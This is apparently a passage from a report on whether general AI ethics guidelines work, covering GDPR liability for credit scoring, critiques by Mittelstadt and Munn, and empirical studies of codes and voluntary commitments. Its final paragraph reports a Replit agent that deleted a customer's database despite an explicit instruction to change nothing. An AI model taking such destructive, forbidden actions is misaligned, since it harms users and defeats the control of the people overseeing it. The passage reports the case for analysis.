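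In the EU, the applicant's best claim is probably under the GDPR, which requires controllers to keep personal data accurate. Article 82 entitles a person to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and the new product liability law leaves that right intact. The CJEU has held that this liability depends on fault, but once the applicant shows a breach and resulting damage, the company must prove that it was in no way responsible.

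| Task | Who has it in the EU |
|---|---|
| Build a score that bank staff can question | The scoring company, from December 2027 |
| Appoint a capable reviewer | The bank, from December 2027 |
| Keep the debt record accurate | The data firm, and any other company that controls a copy |
| Pay the €600 after a breach of the GDPR | The company at fault |
| Pay the €600 if every company took proper care | Nobody |
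| Answer to the applicant by name for the whole decision | Nobody |

If several controllers are responsible for damage from the same processing, the GDPR lets a rejected loan applicant recover the full amount from any one of them, which can then reclaim the others' shares. This suits her much better than India's proposal for proportionate liability. But the companies could argue that recording a debt, calculating a score and refusing a loan are separate operations. If they succeeded, she would have to find out which company was at fault.

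The last two tasks remain unassigned because EU rules mostly place duties on organisations and rarely provide compensation for financial loss unless someone was at fault. Many companies must appoint a data protection officer, whom the applicant can contact, but that officer advises on compliance and is not responsible for lending decisions.

A legislature could fill both gaps by requiring the bank to name an executive who answers for its automated refusals, and by making the bank strictly liable for refusals based on false data. The bank chooses its suppliers and could recover its costs from them by contract. Banks would object to paying for other companies' mistakes, and would pass the cost on to borrowers. But they could cheaply avoid much of that cost by letting each applicant check her recorded debts before deciding on her application.

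## Whether a guideline is at fault for being general

People who write AI guidelines have to cover loans, medical scans and self-driving cars in one document, so they can hardly avoid general language. Critics argue that this language is too vague to change anyone's conduct, and that the vagueness suits the companies involved. Defenders reply that broad principles can achieve things detailed rules can't. Researchers have tested only a few of these claims.

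### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Most AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that such principles would achieve less in AI than in medicine because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: shared aims, a professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and strong accountability. Much has changed since 2019, but more on some of these points than others.

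**Shared aims.** Doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders. This contrast still holds even though the EU has given loan applicants rights against banks, because no bank has to put an applicant's interests before its own. However, the contrast matters less for explanations than Mittelstadt's argument implies. American lenders don't share applicants' aims, but for decades they have had to give reasons for refusals, because the law specifies the duty and lets applicants sue.

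Mittelstadt's point that AI development lacks a professional history like medicine's is still largely correct. Medicine developed its norms over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI has had failures of its own, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, and courts and legislatures have responded to some of them. But developers still come from many fields, share no detailed account of what a good developer does, and may never see the people their work affects.

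**Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, and doctors can draw on earlier cases. In 2019, researchers had tried most methods for building values into technology only in universities. Organisations now have many more tools, including the EU expert group's checklist, Canada's scored questionnaire and the NIST framework. But Mittelstadt asked for proven methods, and these tools are still unproven. Canada's immigration department published its assessment, yet visa applicants could not tell how the department made decisions. Human review, perhaps the most popular method, performs poorly in experiments.

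A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. Most countries let people write software without a licence, so a programmer expelled from a professional body can keep working. That is still true of individuals, but the legal accountability of companies has changed more than anything else on Mittelstadt's list. He already made an exception for data protection law, and the EU has since added the AI Act and extended product liability to software.

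Mittelstadt also wrote that AI ethics would count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The AI Act is a broad framework that grew partly out of guidelines, but it creates no fiduciary duties, so by his test principles have had partial success at most.

His deeper objection is that agreement on a word can hide disagreement about what it requires. The bank and a 23-year-old applicant can both endorse fairness but disagree about whether a lender may mark people down for having just started a job. Someone has to turn the principle into a norm and the norm into a requirement. Each step needs its own justification, so the bank can't defend awarding two points for each year in a job by saying that everyone supports fairness.

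### Uselessness and ethics washing

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because people can define the key words to suit themselves, as when the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because technology companies and computing courses neglect ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn also considers them a dangerous distraction that takes money and people away from better approaches, such as auditing.

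Only the charge of meaninglessness is about generality. A bank with no interest in ethics could ignore a precise rule about sending reasons within 14 days as easily as a vague commitment to fairness. A precise rule is also toothless if it carries no penalty. Munn's claim about distraction depends on the assumption that effort spent on principles is lost to everything else. The EU expert group's work is a counterexample, because it contributed to legislation.

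A related charge is "ethics washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes this as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The strongest version of the charge is that companies publish principles to avoid regulation. Hagendorff adds that principles can calm public critics while a company continues the practices they object to. He also observes that Google's demands were vague when it called for more concrete laws on AI in 2019.

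The most frequently cited example is from that year, when Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its projects against its AI principles. According to Munn, the council would have had no power to veto or halt a project. Google dissolved it less than two weeks later, after employees protested about its membership.

There is also evidence that companies have a motive. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* documents lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and the hiring of former policymakers by large AI companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers found "regulation stifles innovation" to be one of the dominant narratives. Moreno and Aaronson's *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reports significant gaps between the responsible-AI principles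 and the practice of the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

General wording makes ethics washing easier. A bank that promises "fairness" can describe almost any lending policy as fair, but if it promises reasons within 14 days, it has clearly broken that promise when it takes longer. None of this proves that a company published its principles to prevent a law. A company can fail to keep a promise it made sincerely, and one that lobbies openly against regulation may not need principles to hide its opposition. Principles also did not stop the EU from legislating, although they might have delayed it.

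### What general principles are good for

One defence of general principles is that they give people who disagree about details a starting point. They also provide a shared vocabulary. An engineer who notices that a model penalises new employees can raise it as a question of fairness and expect colleagues to recognise the problem.

Principles may also gradually change what a profession regards as normal. Many doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best". A doctor who has come to believe in patients' autonomy will make sure that they understand their options, while one who merely obeys the rule on consent may stop at getting a signature. Similarly, a rule can require a loan officer to send applicants a letter, but it can't easily make the officer care whether they understand it. An officer who believes that applicants deserve reasons will write a more useful letter than one who wants to send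 the shortest lawful reply.

Another defence of general guidelines is that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a system meant to make its own decisions in new situations. Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, contrasts AI guidelines with the rules for steam boilers that an American engineering association devised in 1884 and that became law in full detail in 1907. The drafters could state a maximum pressure in pounds per square inch because they knew what a boiler did and how it failed.

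Héder also cites the Collingridge dilemma. People who regulate a technology early know too little about it, but those who wait may find it too well established to change. General principles are reasonable when little is known about a technology, but they are harder to excuse for older uses of software. Lenders have used credit scores for decades, and it is well known that false records lead to wrong refusals.

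### How human oversight passed into law

Human oversight is the clearest example of a principle that served as a starting point for law. It is part of the first of seven requirements in the EU expert group's guidelines. The group described several kinds of oversight, from intervening in each decision to deciding whether to use the system at all, and largely left organisations to choose among them.

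Stix (2021) describes in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* how the group consulted the public on a draft, published its final text in April 2019, and then tested its checklist with two surveys and 50 day-long interviews with companies. Stix also reports that the European Commission's first plans for a law based the proposed duties for high-risk systems on the seven requirements. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* notes that the AI Act itself refers to the guidelines.

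Legislators added most of what a guideline usually lacks: exact duties for developers and deployers, a list of high-risk uses, a starting date and fines. But they did not give the loan applicant a right to demand oversight, so she still cannot use these provisions to make a person reconsider her score.

The expert group's guidelines gave legislators a value to work with and also divided responsibilities between developers and deployers, much as the Act now does. That is a reason for guideline writers to name the responsible parties even when they expect a legislature to settle the rest.

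The process is also slow. The duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, more than eight years after the group published its text. And the example may be unusual, since Stix found few clear changes in government policy traceable to a particular set of principles. She said it might be too soon to judge, because most of the principles were then less than two years old.

### Whether the defence excuses a missing duty-bearer

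The defences of generality explain why a guideline might not define a fair decision or a good explanation, but they do much less to explain why it would not name who has to make the decision fairly or give the explanation. The five questions in the first section distinguish between these two omissions.

| What the guideline leaves open | Does the variety of AI's uses excuse it? |
|---|---|
| What must the party do? | Largely, because a useful explanation of a loan differs from one of a medical scan |
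| When? | Partly, although "in time to appeal" would suit most decisions |
| Who owes the duty? | Rarely, because "the organisation that makes the decision" suits most uses |
| To whom? | Rarely, because "the person the decision is about" suits most uses |
| What follows from a breach? | No, but the issuer may have no power to impose a penalty |

The law often sets an open standard but specifies who must meet it. In negligence law, "reasonable care" means something different for a surgeon and a lorry driver, but both know they must take it. The GDPR leaves "meaningful information" for courts to interpret, but requires the controller to supply it to the person concerned. A guideline could do the same in one sentence: "The organisation that makes a decision about a person must give that person reasons she can understand and use." This would cover hiring and housing as well as lending, and it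 would still be clear that a bank must explain its own lending decisions.

A guideline can assign responsibility for a decision by naming a role instead of a company, even when several companies share in the decision in ways its drafters could not predict. The Association for Computing Machinery did this in 2017 when it made institutions responsible for decisions by the algorithms they use. When roles are unclear, as when several companies' agents act together, the guideline can require the companies to choose one of them to answer for the decision and tell the affected person which one.

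A campaign group or professional body has no authority over a bank, which is a good reason not to threaten it with fines. But a recommendation needs no authority, so this doesn't excuse failing to recommend that the bank explain its decisions. Companies have the weakest excuse, since they can name one of their own offices and commit it to replying.

A more likely explanation is that committees want to avoid arguing about who will bear the cost, but that doesn't justify the omission.

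### Whether guidelines change what people do

The experiment critics cite most often tested a general code of ethics for computing, not an AI guideline. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code with access to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

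Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. Two scenarios resembled well-known scandals, one over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests and the other over an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo before joining Uber.

| Choice | Group | Saw the code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write test-evading software | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
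| | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy company data to a personal drive | Students | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| | Professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. Munn concludes that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", but the study recorded only what people said they would do at an imaginary company.

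The groups were also too small to rule out a useful effect. When opinion on a question is evenly split, a study with groups of about 50 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The comparison group had just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants spent only a few minutes with the code, so the experiment could not test whether principles change a profession's culture over years.

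One result suggests that concrete cases work better than codes. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal was willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But McNamara and colleagues did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may care more about ethics.

Studies in other fields have mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that may explain the difference. It found no discernible effect from merely having a code, but did find one when an organisation made the code part of its culture and enforced it.

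More recent evidence from AI companies fits that finding. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about their use of generative AI. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed to them or the organisation had principles. Uncertainty and a sense that responsibility was spread among many people held managers back. They could review their own work or protect private data without much support, but they needed their superiors' backing for audits and delayed launches.

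The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that principles caused the good practices. Leaders who care about ethics may be more likely both to write principles and to pay for audits. The finding about diffuse responsibility matters most here, because it suggests that a guideline that doesn't say who is responsible may discourage even well-meaning people from acting.

### Promises to the White House

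In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored lowest, at 13%.

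Vague wording made the commitments hard to check. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores (76%). Ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons they disagreed. The companies had promised, for example, to work on "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

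Precise wording did not guarantee compliance either. One commitment, to offer rewards or similar schemes for outsiders who report weaknesses, is easy to understand and check, yet eight companies scored zero on it. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A more precise promise at least lets outsiders see when a company has provided no evidence of keeping it.

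The commitments also did not distinguish among the companies they addressed. Half of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Others promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, although they largely did not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, identify which companies each commitment binds, and require those companies to publish evidence.

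These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. They also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. The first companies to sign averaged 69% and the second group 45%. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Principles as instructions to software

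Developers now also write instructions for the AI agents that help them program. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 files of these instructions from 8,893 open-source projects. They used two language models to find statements matching any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, checked samples by hand, and found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

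The statements are far more specific than the principles. Accountability mostly becomes a requirement to get a person's approval, and transparency becomes an instruction to explain the work and report it honestly. This weakens the claim that nobody can turn such principles into rules. However, the developers may have been following good engineering practice without thinking about ethics.

The rules in the files also mainly concern developers, project maintainers and other contributors, whereas Australia's principles aim to protect users and society. Almost all the transparency statements are about reporting to developers and maintainers. If programmers at the scoring company wrote similar instructions, their agent might explain to them every change it made to the scoring formula, without anyone explaining a refusal to the applicant.

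Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions. The Replit agent that wiped a customer's database had an explicit instruction to change nothing, so even a precise rule can fail. Gao and colleagues suggest enforcing specific limits with permission settings, which can block an agent from deleting a database whether or not it follows its instructions.
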